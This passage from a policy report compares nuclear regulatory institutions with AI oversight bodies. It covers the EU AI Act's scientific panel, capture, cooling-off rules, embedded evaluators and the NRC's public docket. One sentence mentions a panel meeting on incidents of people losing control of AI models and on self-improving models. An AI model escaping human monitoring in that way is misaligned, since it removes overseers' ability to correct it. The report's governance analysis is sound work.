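The narrower remit has already limited the ACRS's work. This year, its review of the NRC's proposal to rewrite the reactor licensing rules covered only the novel aspects of five topics. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked Nieh what part the ACRS had played in the 27 rulemakings that follow from the order.

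### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has copied the committee model for AI more closely than any other jurisdiction. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025 and appointed 60 members to renewable two-year terms on 1 June 2026.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains how the Commission chose them. Each EU and European Economic Area country has at least one expert and no country more than three. At least 80 per cent must come from the EU or its associated countries in the European Free Trade Association. Ten of the members on the European Commission's list come from elsewhere, including two each from the United States, Britain and Canada. National quotas help the panel to win the trust of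 27 governments, but they cost it some expertise, since much of the work on testing frontier models happens in San Francisco and London.

The conflict rules resemble those for a nuclear committee. Members must have no conflict of interest with AI providers, serve in a personal capacity and take instructions from nobody. They publish declarations of interest. Most are academics. Conflicts are harder to judge for members from groups that test models for developers, an issue that belongs with the rules on hiring.

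The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority must approve the alert, or 31 members if all 60 vote. The alert names the provider and sets out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, request measures or classify the model as a systemic risk, which places extra duties on its developer.

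If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Office can refuse. The law therefore protects the panel's right to speak better than its ability to get information. Its members have other jobs and no laboratory, and they have only a customer's access to closed models unless the Commission appoints them to carry out an evaluation. The Act also allows the Commission to act on an alert but does not require it to.

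The panel is only six months old and has done little in public. It had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, how far humans can still monitor models, and models that improve themselves. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but no public evidence shows that the panel prompted them.

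The AI Office has made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its Lead Scientific Adviser, and in November he was still listed as a panel member. If he holds both posts, he advises the Office from inside while belonging to the group that is supposed to warn it from outside. The NRC does not let its staff sit on the reactor committee, and the EU could follow that rule by replacing him on the panel.

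### Institutes with no regulator to advise

UK AISI and CAISI already do much of what a technical support organisation does. They have technical staff, public money and their own test methods, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 was an independent check like those nuclear experts make. But no regulator has to make decisions based on their work. IRSN's opinion on a cracked pipe mattered because ASN could keep the reactor shut. When UK AISI finds a flaw in a model, it tells the developer and ministers. The developer may fix the flaw, but ministers have no power to delay the release.

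The developer is then both the subject of the test and the main user of the result. The institute's staff will naturally count the repairs they prompted as successes, and they also need the company's goodwill to see its next model. IRSN faced a similar temptation from the services it sold.

The EU has a regulator with legal powers and a part-time panel, but no public institute the size of AISI. Nuclear support bodies have worked across borders, as when GRS and IRSN's predecessor set up a joint company in the 1990s to help regulators in eastern Europe. An agreement for UK AISI to test models at the AI Office's request would make technical sense for both sides, but Britain's wish to stay on good terms with American developers would make it hard to sign.

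British policy groups disagree about what AISI should become. The Tony Blair Institute's joint position paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), recommends a statute making AISI an independent arm's-length body without regulatory powers. It argues that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and that giving it the power to punish them would end that cooperation. It also argues that the science of testing is too young to support detailed rules, and that a British ban on a model would do little for safety because most AI development happens abroad. Under its proposal, existing regulators would enforce any binding rules, and ministers could hold interim powers until a new regulator proved necessary. The institute suggests following the example of the National Data Guardian, a statutory adviser on health data whose guidance another body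 backs with penalties. It also warns that an earlier British advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent and never did.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes the reverse, that Parliament turn AISI into a licensing authority. The campaign group argues for this on the grounds that developers' promises are voluntary and the danger may extend to human extinction. Companies would need licences to train large models, run large data centres and build applications on licensed models. An AI Security Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. This goes much further than the statute ministers promised AISI in January 2025.

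The Tony Blair Institute's most important argument, the one about trust, depends on access remaining voluntary. Reactor operators sent IRSN their data because the regulator could require it, not because they trusted IRSN. If Parliament gave AISI a legal right to test models, the institute would lose less by offending a company. The proposal also slightly weakens its own argument by giving AISI the job of monitoring compliance and reporting on it publicly. If AISI names a company for breaking its commitments, it will make little difference to the company that another body sets the fine. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI contributed to the paper, without necessarily agreeing with it, and companies have an obvious interest in an examiner that cannot punish them.

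ControlAI is right that someone must be able to act on findings, but its plan puts the testers, the licensing and the shutdown power in one organisation under DSIT, which was promoting AI at the time. The French merger also combined technical experts with the regulator, but the French authority is independent of ministers. Under ControlAI's plan, the scientific group would "work closely" with the board, with no duty to publish its advice and no right to a response.

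A regulator and a separate institute, with a legal duty to exchange questions and answers, would avoid both problems. The serious objection is that a second body would compete with AISI for the same few hundred people. A small country might have to put everyone in one organisation, as Japan did, but it could still afford an outside review committee. Twelve members working 60 days a year at $1,200 a day would cost $864,000, less than 1 per cent of a $100 million budget.

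### A design for AI

The institute should employ the people who run the tests, and the review committee should read their work and the regulator's. The statute should set a minimum size for the committee, perhaps nine members, because the NRC's committee had a legal maximum but no minimum until this year. Dividing appointments among several bodies, such as the legislature, the national science academy and the regulator, would prevent any one of them from choosing a friendly majority. Members could serve one four-year term, with a quarter of the seats changing each year, and elect their own chair. They should not work for the regulator or the institute while serving. At least one member should come from aviation, nuclear power or another hazardous industry, since a committee of AI researchers may share assumptions that none of them notices.

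Companies should be legally required to provide access and computing for every model above a set threshold, including models they use only internally, and the regulator must be able to compel them to do so. A third of the committee should be able to request a particular test, as a third of the EU panel can request information. Unlike with the EU panel's requests, the regulator would have to order the test or publish its reasons for refusing.

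The institute should send its opinion to the regulator before the regulator decides, name the people who wrote it, and publish it no later than the decision. Committee members who disagree should be able to attach their reasons. The public version can omit details that would help an attacker, and the rules on public records should govern those omissions.

The regulator's duty to answer gives the advice its force, and the NRC's abandoned 90-day rule is a good start. AI needs shorter deadlines, because a developer may have replaced its model within 90 days. For a new release, the sequence could run like this:

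1. On day 0 the developer gives the institute the model and its own safety case.
2. By day 30 the institute sends the regulator its opinion, including what it could not test.
3. By day 37 the committee adds a letter, if it wants to.
4. By day 45 the regulator decides and publishes the opinion, the letter and its reply. For each recommendation it states whether it accepts it and, if not, why.

In an emergency, the regulator could act first and obtain the opinion within two weeks, as should have happened after the June order against Anthropic's models. The regulator should reply to a formal alert from the committee within 14 days. If it misses the deadline, the alert should go automatically to the legislature, so the regulator cannot suppress a warning by ignoring it.

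In a country with an AI safety institute but no AI regulator, a minister could have the same duty to answer each serious finding in public, even without the power to stop a release. Britain could adopt this in a short bill. A minister who had to keep explaining that the government had no legal power to act would have a reason to ask Parliament for that power.

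## Hiring from AI companies and rules for staff who leave

A regulator, a testing institute and a review committee would all recruit from the same few hundred people, many of whom learned their work at a frontier developer or would like a job at one. A body that hires none of these people has to rely on the companies' accounts of what their models can do, while the staff of a body that hires only from this group may judge risk the way the companies do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar problem for legislators, who know they lack expertise and ask dominant technology companies for it, though these companies are "not disinterested".

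Capture takes two forms, which need different remedies. Material capture works through rewards, such as the job an official hopes to get from a company after leaving. Cultural capture works through shared assumptions. The law professor James Kwak, discussing how financial regulators behaved before the 2008 crisis, explained that officials tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or see socially. Because a law can make officials wait before taking a company job but can't control their opinions, the remedy for cultural capture is to change whom the staff work with and where they come from.

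Evidence is mixed on whether officials go easier on firms they might later work for. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But research on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission mostly found that those who later joined private firms had been tougher, presumably because a record of winning hard cases impresses employers. Both effects could occur at an AI institute. An examiner who wants a job at a developer has a strong incentive to find a clever flaw in its model, but much less incentive to insist on publishing it or to recommend delaying the release.

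### Japan's rule against going back

Before Fukushima, Japan's industry ministry moved its officials, including nuclear inspectors, between posts every few years. An inspector who made trouble for the nuclear power division could end up working for it. The 2012 act that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) therefore forbids transfers from its staff to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. The ban, known as the no-return rule, allowed exceptions only in the first five years, and only when unavoidable.

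When the rule began, nobody had decided which bodies counted as promoting nuclear energy. Three years later, a government review team (2015) was still asking for a definition in its draft final report on strengthening nuclear safety administration. In his reply to the review the same day, Yasuhiro Shimizu (2015), the head of the NRA's staff, wrote that the commissioners also had to decide what to do about officials who went back by way of another department. The commissioners adopted a policy that month, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The Japanese press reported that it barred staff from returning to the offices that promote nuclear power but let them return to the rest of the industry ministry.

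The rule also doesn't cover where people come from. Toshiyuki Koganeya, a senior Japanese regulator, joined the industry ministry in 1994 and moved into nuclear regulation in 2011, according to a biography published by the NRC. Such careers were unavoidable at first, since few other people knew the work. But in 2022 the Japanese press reported that former industry ministry officials held all three top staff posts at the regulator.

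That summer the ministry wanted to let reactors run for longer. According to Hajime Matsukubo's (2023) briefing on the merging of regulation and promotion, NRA staff met or telephoned ministry officials about the change several times from 28 July. On 24 August the prime minister asked for a review of the limit, and on 28 September the commissioners first told their staff to arrange a hearing with the ministry. Matsukubo's organisation, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), published internal documents about the talks in December, and the regulator's staff confirmed them six days later. In January an NRA employee collected a new set of the ministry's papers from an official at a Tokyo underground station. The staff had thrown away their own copies because, they said, the copies had notes on them.

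CNIC campaigns against nuclear power, but the NRA admitted that the talks took place. It is less clear whether they changed the outcome. The commissioners approved the new system in February 2023, with one of the five voting against. Nobody had broken the no-return rule, because nobody had transferred. The rule doesn't cover contact between former colleagues, so an AI statute should also require the body to publish its contacts with the ministry that promotes AI.

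Rules about jobs are much easier to enforce against junior staff. In a notice on a breach of the re-employment rules (2017), the NRA reported that a researcher on loan from a public institute had broken the law by sending the institute a CV. The researcher was due to return there anyway, and the institute had asked for the application. The NRA issued a caution.

Japan's no-return rule has made recruitment harder, though it is hard to say by how much. Shimizu warned in 2015 that the regulator needed a steady supply of people from other ministries. In 2026 an IAEA review team recommended that the government make it easier for NRA staff to move. The NRA staff's draft personnel strategy (2026), put before the commissioners on 2 September, shows that nearly half the workforce is 50 or older. The regulator hired 18 experienced engineers for safety reviews and inspections in fiscal 2014, but only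 4 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The draft proposes examining the problems caused by the no-return and re-employment rules, while keeping the regulator independent.

The no-return rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the shortage. In slides for a talk on training people for nuclear regulation, the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka (2026), attributes a fall in the number of students choosing nuclear subjects to the Fukushima accident. His recruitment figures also show 75 successful candidates in mechanical engineering for 156 planned posts, a shortage that extends far beyond one agency.

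Masaya Yasui recalls that the NRA's founders wanted its staff to have a different culture from both the old inspectorate and Tokyo's policy ministries, and wrote a mission statement to that end. According to the draft strategy, officials who lived through the accident are retiring and may leave too few people to carry on that mission. An AI body's first staff would have no comparable shared experience.

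### American limits on shares, jobs and postings

American law regulates three things separately: what officials own, what they do after leaving, and how long they stay close to one company.

The NRC forbids most of its technical and senior staff, and their spouses and minor children, to own shares in companies on a published list that includes reactor owners and applicants. This means no one has to decide whether a holding is large enough to matter. The rule depends on the list being easy to draw up and the shares being easy to sell.

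The general federal law on leaving government is narrow. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they handled personally. Former senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. Neither rule stops an NRC inspector from taking a job with the owner of a plant they inspected, as long as someone else represents the owner before the government.

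Banking law goes further. In 2004 Congress barred senior bank examiners from working for a bank for one year after leaving government if they had led its examination for at least two of their last twelve months. Congress acted after the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank went to work for Riggs, which had handled money for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. An examiner who breaks the ban can be removed from the new job or fined up to $250,000. The ban is a better model for AI than the general law, because an AI examiner's knowledge is very valuable to the company even if the examiner never speaks to the government again.

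The limit on postings addresses cultural capture. An NRC resident inspector may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. An inspector who has spent a decade at the same plant may stop noticing its odd practices, or may hesitate to write up a friend. The agency loses knowledge under this rule, since every plant has quirks that take a newcomer months to learn.

Seven years at one company is too long for an AI examiner, because the company may replace its whole research organisation in that time. Three years would be better. In a team of six, two members could move each year, leaving four who know the company. Examiners from different teams should also study one question, such as how developers control their internal models, at every company at the same time. They would then see which company's explanations the other companies find strange.

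### Training that does not depend on the companies

Many NRC inspectors learned about reactors in the US Navy, which has run its own since the 1950s. The navy trains them at public expense and does not sell electricity. The NRC adds its own courses and plant simulators at a centre in Tennessee. In Japan, the NRA pays for university programmes in nuclear regulation.

An official who learned the job outside the company they regulate, and who can find work elsewhere, has less reason to defer to it. Hiring from these sources does not guarantee independent judgment, though, because power companies also hire navy veterans, and an inspector and a plant manager may have served on the same kind of submarine.

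Nuclear regulators can hire people trained in the navy, but no government trains frontier models, so AI regulators have no equivalent source of staff. Intelligence agencies are the closest substitute. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, became UK AISI's interim director in 2025. People from that background understand cyberattacks, but few have trained a large model. Universities can teach the methods, though their researchers often rely on companies for grants, computing or access to models. Until there is a public route for gaining this experience, an AI body will have to hire from the companies and manage the conflicts of interest.

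A modest version of such a route is affordable. Funding forty doctoral students at $80,000 a year would cost $3.2 million, and each could spend a year inside the institute. They would start out knowing less about the best systems than company recruits and would need several years to catch up.

### Who has moved, and in which direction

Both institutes have senior staff who used to work at companies whose models the institutes test. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Jade Leung, who was UK AISI's chief technology officer before the Cabinet Office named her vice-chair in September, worked on governance at OpenAI. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Collin Burns, whom the White House removed in April, came from Anthropic.

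People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon afterwards joined Anthropic, which had signed a testing agreement with the institute in 2024. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

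No public evidence suggests that any of these people favoured the companies. UK AISI, which has former OpenAI staff in senior jobs, has found vulnerabilities that OpenAI had to list in its safety documents. But these examples don't show how common such moves are. An institute could make this clear by publishing how many staff join from developers and leave for them each year.

Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked a wider question in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts mostly feared that there would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The channels they named most often were:

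| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials discuss the companies' preferred problems | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, through funding and ties to researchers | 10 |
| Managing information, by choosing what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through the companies' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Future jobs are not among the six channels in the table. This is a reason to doubt that cooling-off rules alone would do much, and Wei and his co-authors recommend independent funding, stronger ethics rules, and building expertise in government and civil society. But the table counts how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much each one matters. The group was also small, with 17 people, and in 2024 the United States had no AI regulator whose examiners a company might want to hire.

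### The rules that now apply

In the United States, CAISI's staff come under the general federal rules. A new employee normally stays out of cases involving a former employer for one year. President Biden had his political appointees pledge to wait two years, but President Trump revoked the pledge on his first day back in office. The one-year rule covers specific cases, such as a test of one company's model. It does not clearly cover general work, so a researcher who left a developer last month could help write the testing standard for the whole industry.

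Officials may not work on a matter that affects a company while they are negotiating a job with it, and senior officials must report such talks within three days. Waivers can make these rules ineffective. In 2025 the White House gave its AI adviser, David Sacks, written waivers that let him work on AI policy while he still had financial interests in the technology.

Until 13 October 2025, Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials on new jobs. It could not enforce its advice, and its own chairman had criticised it as toothless. Days before it closed, it cleared Sunak's two roles on condition that he did not lobby the government for the companies within two years of leaving office. The government gave ACOBA's work on ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, and its work on senior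 officials to the Civil Service Commission. Ministers who seriously break the rules may now have to repay their severance money.

The reform barely affects the people who test models. For staff below the top grades, departments decide whether to impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying for up to two years. UK AISI's department is now the Cabinet Office, which also leads on AI adoption. A researcher who ignores the conditions risks little more than embarrassment. Parliament could fix this by writing a short ban into the statute that ministers promised AISI, with a penalty for the company as well as the employee.

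### What a ban costs a recruit

Pay makes these rules harder to impose on AI staff than on nuclear inspectors. UK AISI has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Ordinary US federal pay scales end just below $200,000. Leading developers often advertise research jobs at $300,000 or more, and shares can be worth more than the salary.

Suppose a researcher earns $180,000 at a public institute and could earn $600,000, including shares, at a developer. If a ban keeps her out of the developer for *n* years and she earns *A* a year in the meantime, she loses:

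forgone pay = *n* × ($600,000 − *A*)

| While she waits | One-year ban | Two-year ban | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes a university job at $180,000 | $420,000 | $840,000 | Nothing |
| She has no work and no pay | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | Nothing |
| She has no work, and the state keeps paying her $180,000 | $420,000 | $840,000 | $180,000 or $360,000 |

She gives up $420,000 for each year at the institute, or $1.26 million if she stays for three years. A one-year ban adds a third to that, and a two-year ban adds two-thirds. Recruits can calculate this before accepting the job, so a long ban may mostly keep good people out.

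The case for a two-year ban is also weaker in AI than in nuclear power. The ban protects the public from an examiner who sells inside knowledge or contacts. An engineer's knowledge of a reactor stays useful for decades, while details of an unreleased model may be worth little after a year. A one-year ban seems enough, covering any developer whose models the employee examined in the twelve months before leaving.

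At a very small institute, that could mean every developer. A permanent team for each company solves part of the problem, because a member of the Anthropic team would then be free to join Google. But Google might value what she knows about Anthropic, so she also needs a duty of secrecy that continues after she leaves. Japan's act imposes such a duty on the NRA's commissioners, with up to a year in prison for breaking it, according to the NRA's English translation.

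The state should pay former staff during the waiting period if it wants the ban to hold. Otherwise only people with savings can afford to work there, and the others will press for exemptions. The European Central Bank already pays some former staff part of their salary if its cooling-off rules leave them without work. The cost would be manageable for CAISI, which has about 30 staff and a $10 million appropriation. If six leave in a year and two of them have offers from a developer they examined, paying both for a year at $180,000 each would cost $360,000, or 3.6 per cent of the appropriation. If all six had such offers, it would cost $1.08 million, which would strain CAISI's budget.

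Voters may dislike paying someone to wait for a $600,000 job. The institute can reduce this objection by deducting the leaver's other earnings from her payments and offering her useful work, such as teaching or testing models whose weights are public. The work also keeps her skills fresh.

Even with a one-year waiting period, a company can reward institute staff by promising them a job that starts in 13 months. The institute therefore needs to require staff at every grade to report job talks with AI companies at once, and it should move anyone who reports them off work on that company's models the same day.

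### Recusal, shares and secondments

Recusal, which means staying out of decisions where one has a conflict of interest, is the least burdensome tool. It works well in a large agency, but in a small body that oversees five developers, a recruit from one of them must stay out of a fifth of the work for a year, and a recruit who has worked for two must stay out of two-fifths. If the director and the chief scientist both come from the same company, nobody at the top can sign a report on its models, so whoever appoints them should consider their former employers together.

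The same rule should apply to outside experts. An advisory panel member who works for a group that tests models for developers should stay out of matters involving any company that paid the group or gave it substantial free computing in the past year.

Recusal cannot remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares in an AI developer. A former Anthropic employee who still owns Anthropic shares could avoid all work on Anthropic and still gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Recruits must therefore sell their shares, which is difficult when the developer is a private company, because they may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale. The statute could require each developer to buy back a recruit's vested shares within 90 days at the price of the last arranged sale.

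Tax is the other obstacle. A recruit who sells shares worth $2 million that cost her almost nothing could owe about $476,000 in federal tax at the top rate. American law lets federal officials postpone the tax when ethics rules force them to sell, if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Other countries should adopt a similar rule if they don't have one. A blind trust is no substitute for selling a private company's shares, because the owner still knows what the trust holds.

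The Japanese act also requires the NRA to publish rules on donations from nuclear companies for its commissioners' research. The act bars operators' employees from becoming commissioners but does not mention former employees. A 2012 guideline excluded people who had worked in the industry in the previous three years, but a later government set it aside when it appointed new commissioners in 2014, so protection of this kind should be in the act itself. France makes its nuclear commissioners declare their interests over the previous five years, and an AI body could ask the same of its leaders and senior examiners.

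Secondments are the weakest arrangement for independence, because the employee still has a career at the company. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) complains that the number of people on loan to the NRA from private companies has risen considerably since 2012. Some came from companies that the NRA regulates, or their subcontractors, and worked in its licensing departments and regional offices. They are not allowed to handle their own company's business, and CNIC accepts that they are a small part of a staff of 1,064. But they work alongside the people who do handle it, and will return to their companies with a good idea of how those people think.

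An AI institute should not take staff on loan from frontier developers. It should ask the developers' employees to resign and sell their shares before they join. Some will refuse, since a loan is an easy way to try public service for a year. The institute can still borrow staff from universities, national laboratories and other safety regulators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see what pre-release tests miss, such as how a company uses its newest models internally. But they are more exposed to cultural capture than other examiners because they share an office with the people they are checking.

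They resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, but a promise by a company supplies few of the protections that those inspectors have:

| | NRC resident inspector | Evaluator embedded under a voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The NRC | An outside organisation |
| Right to be there | The licence and federal rules; the operator cannot withdraw it | The company's permission |
| Length of stay | Seven years at most at one plant | Whatever the two sides agree |
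| Shares in the company | Forbidden | Depends on the evaluator's employer |
| Later job at the company | Allowed, with limits on dealing with the NRC | Depends on the contract |
| Serious finding | Goes to an agency that can order a shutdown | Goes wherever the contract allows |

Companies' promises to let outside evaluators in are still worth having, because no government currently has the power to put its own people there. Companies that let outsiders in now will also find it harder to argue later that doing so is impractical. But a company that can end the arrangement will tend to keep the evaluators it finds reasonable, even if it acts in good faith.

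Zoë Baird, until recently a senior adviser to the US commerce secretary, argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that the government should require embedded independent reviewers right away, while a commission spends six months on the rest of the law. A requirement would remove the company's power to send reviewers home, which is the worst weakness in the table, but it would not settle who chooses or pays them.

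A law could cover outside evaluators with a few rules. A public body would assign the evaluators and pay them from a pooled fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. No evaluator would stay at one company for more than two years, a shorter limit than for the public body's own examiners because evaluators have closer contact with the company. Evaluators could not own shares in any developer, and they could not work for a company they had checked until a year after leaving. They would report to the public body and the company at the same time, and the company could ask for the removal of trade secrets but not of conclusions.

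Until a law exists, outsiders can judge the promises by asking each company for its contract with the evaluators. If the contract lets the company end the arrangement without giving reasons, or approve reports before anyone else sees them, the evaluators are closer to consultants than to inspectors.

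## Public records and confidential model testing

An evaluator whose contract lets the company approve its reports cannot tell the public much. A reactor builder has no such veto. When it applies to the NRC for a licence, the agency opens a public docket, which holds the application, the staff's analyses, outside comments and the decision. The agency decides what to keep out of the docket. A recent case in Texas shows how this process works and how much faster the NRC now completes it.

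### One reactor case from application to permit

On 31 March 2025 Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied for a permit to build four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow site in Calhoun County. Sixteen days later the NRC put the public version of the application, Long Mott Energy's *Submittal of Construction Permit Application for Long Mott Generating Station* (2025), in its online library.

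The staff accepted the application for review on 12 May. NRC reviewers can send a company formal written questions, which go into the docket with the answers. They can also audit the company, reading its calculations and talking to its engineers without requiring it to file everything. An audit is quicker but leaves a less complete record, so the NRC publishes a plan and a summary and expects the company to file anything the staff rely on. The NRC's index of the case, *Long Mott Generating Station Xe-100 Power Reactor Application Documents*, lists the audit plan and eight supplements that the company filed between August and December 2025.

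In June the NRC invited requests for a hearing. San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, an environmental group, filed one on 11 August, and a licensing board took up the case. The board's three administrative judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, work for the NRC but not for the staff reviewing the application. To get a hearing, the group had to show standing, which means that the decision could harm it or its members. It also needed at least one admissible contention, which is a specific, supported claim that something in the application is wrong or missing and matters to the decision.

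NRC precedent presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has standing. The company argued that this radius did not suit its type of reactor. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026) acknowledged the argument but followed the precedent. The company also argued that none of the contentions deserved a hearing, while the NRC's staff thought narrow parts of three did. The staff changed their position on some of them after the company filed more information.

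In January 2026 the board admitted only part of one contention, about whether the company had shown that it could pay for the plant. Within six weeks the company added information to its application. The board dismissed the claim in two stages, in March and June, because the new information left nothing to decide, and it closed the case without hearing witnesses. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) of 7 August, the commissioners dismissed the company's appeal against the January ruling as moot. They left open the group's petition for review of the board's decisions. The petition looked unlikely to succeed, since Long Mott Energy's *Answer Opposing San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper’s Petition for Discretionary Review* (2026) cites precedents under which the commissioners may decline such petitions and give boards "substantial deference" when they accept them.

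US law also requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. The NRC's *Mandatory Hearing for Long Mott Energy, LLC's Construction Permit Application* (2026) scheduled one for 22 September at a community centre in Port Lavaca. After a staff presentation, the public could comment for up to three hours, at five minutes per speaker, or in writing until 6 October.

In October, the staff finished their safety evaluation, which explains why they think the design meets the rules. Kovaleski notes in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that this was a month early. The NRC issued the permit on 9 November, just under 18 months after accepting the application. Dow has not yet decided to build, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*, and it needs a separate licence to run the reactors.

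A party that loses at the NRC has 60 days to challenge the final order in a federal court of appeals. The judges review the agency's record to see whether it followed the law and gave adequate reasons. They do not decide for themselves whether the reactor is safe. Opponents seldom find it easy to challenge the NRC in court. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's use of a generic environmental analysis of severe accidents in licence renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). Opponents of restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan lost because they had sued in a district court (CBS News, 2026, *Lawsuit challenging decisions in Palisades Nuclear Power Plant restart effort dismissed*).

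### What the NRC withholds and who decides

A company that wants the NRC to keep part of an application secret must request this and swear that it treats the information as confidential. It must also explain how publication would harm its competitive position and supply a version that the public can read. The NRC then decides whether to withhold the information. Even for a genuine trade secret, it must weigh the company's interest against the public's right to know the basis for its decision on the application.

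Security-sensitive material follows a different process because the agency has its own reasons to withhold it. Classified information and detailed plans for guarding a plant get the strictest protection. A lower category covers unclassified material that could still help an attacker. At Long Mott, this category included 14 figures and a study of what would happen if an aircraft hit the plant.

Waterkeeper could still see this material. It asked for access on 20 June 2025, the staff agreed ten days later, and the company did not object. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Protective Order Governing Specific Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information)* (2025) named seven people on the group's side, including its lawyer, its founder and two consultants. Each had to sign a sworn agreement, log every copy, keep the material away from AI services and destroy it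 after the case. Anyone who filed a document containing it had 14 days to put a redacted version on the public docket.

The group used this access to write another contention, about the aircraft study. The board rejected it because the company did not have to submit such a study at this stage. The ruling might have contained sensitive details, so the board at first sent it only to the parties. On the same day, the board published a short summary in its *Notice Regarding Issuance of Decision on Intervention Petition Supplement* (2026) and promised a public version. One weakness of these procedures is that the protective order lets the company approve the redactions in its opponents' filings. A judge would settle a dispute only if someone raised it.

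### Why an open file makes capture harder

Even a regulator captured by industry has to publish its reasons. Anyone can compare Long Mott Energy's claims with the staff's evaluation and Waterkeeper's objections, so an official who ignored a weak point would risk an outsider noticing it. The company also added fuel and flooding data to its file after Waterkeeper's challenge, even though Waterkeeper lost. This is only modest evidence that the public docket is useful, because the admitted claim was about money and the company might have supplied the data for the staff's review anyway.

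Public records also reveal attempts to pressure the regulator. In a contested case, NRC rules forbid interested outsiders to discuss the merits privately with the judges or commissioners, and an official who receives such a message must put it on the record. When the NRC's staff changed their view of Waterkeeper's contentions, they had to tell the board and cite the company filings that had persuaded them.

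The docket is less useful against pressure that comes before any particular case. A presidential order had already set an 18-month limit, so nobody had to tell the Long Mott reviewers privately to hurry.

### Delay, cost and the new hearing rules

The NRC accepts that its contested hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that the process is also formalistic and costly, and that the disputes often have little to do with safety or the environment.

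Cost is the weaker complaint. The NRC estimated that its proposed changes would save the agency and the other participants $51.7 million over five years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). The savings come to about $10 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the NRC's budget. Delay can cost a company far more, because it pays interest on borrowed money while it waits. But at Long Mott the board closed the contested case more than three months before the staff finished their review, so the case did not hold up the permit. A full hearing would have taken longer, since the board heard no witnesses there.

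Critics also say that rich opponents can use hearings to exhaust an applicant. At Long Mott the applicant was the rich party. The objection is more serious for AI, because a rival developer could afford to intervene in every case to delay a competitor and read its secrets. An AI body should therefore never admit a developer's rivals to its confidential files.

The NRC has shortened its procedures in several steps. In November 2025 it rescinded some of its rules of practice with immediate effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In May 2026 it completed Long Mott's environmental review with a short assessment instead of a full impact statement. POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott’s Environmental Review on a Faster Path* reports that this review took less than a year, compared with three to six years for full statements in past commercial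 cases.

The mandatory hearing changed the same month, when the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect. The commissioners used to hold this hearing at the end of a case to check their staff's work. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes a new policy that emphasises early public participation instead. The firm, which represents Long Mott Energy, calls the wider programme a "deregulatory sprint". Early comments are more likely to change a review, but at the Port Lavaca session the public had to comment before the staff had finished their safety evaluation.

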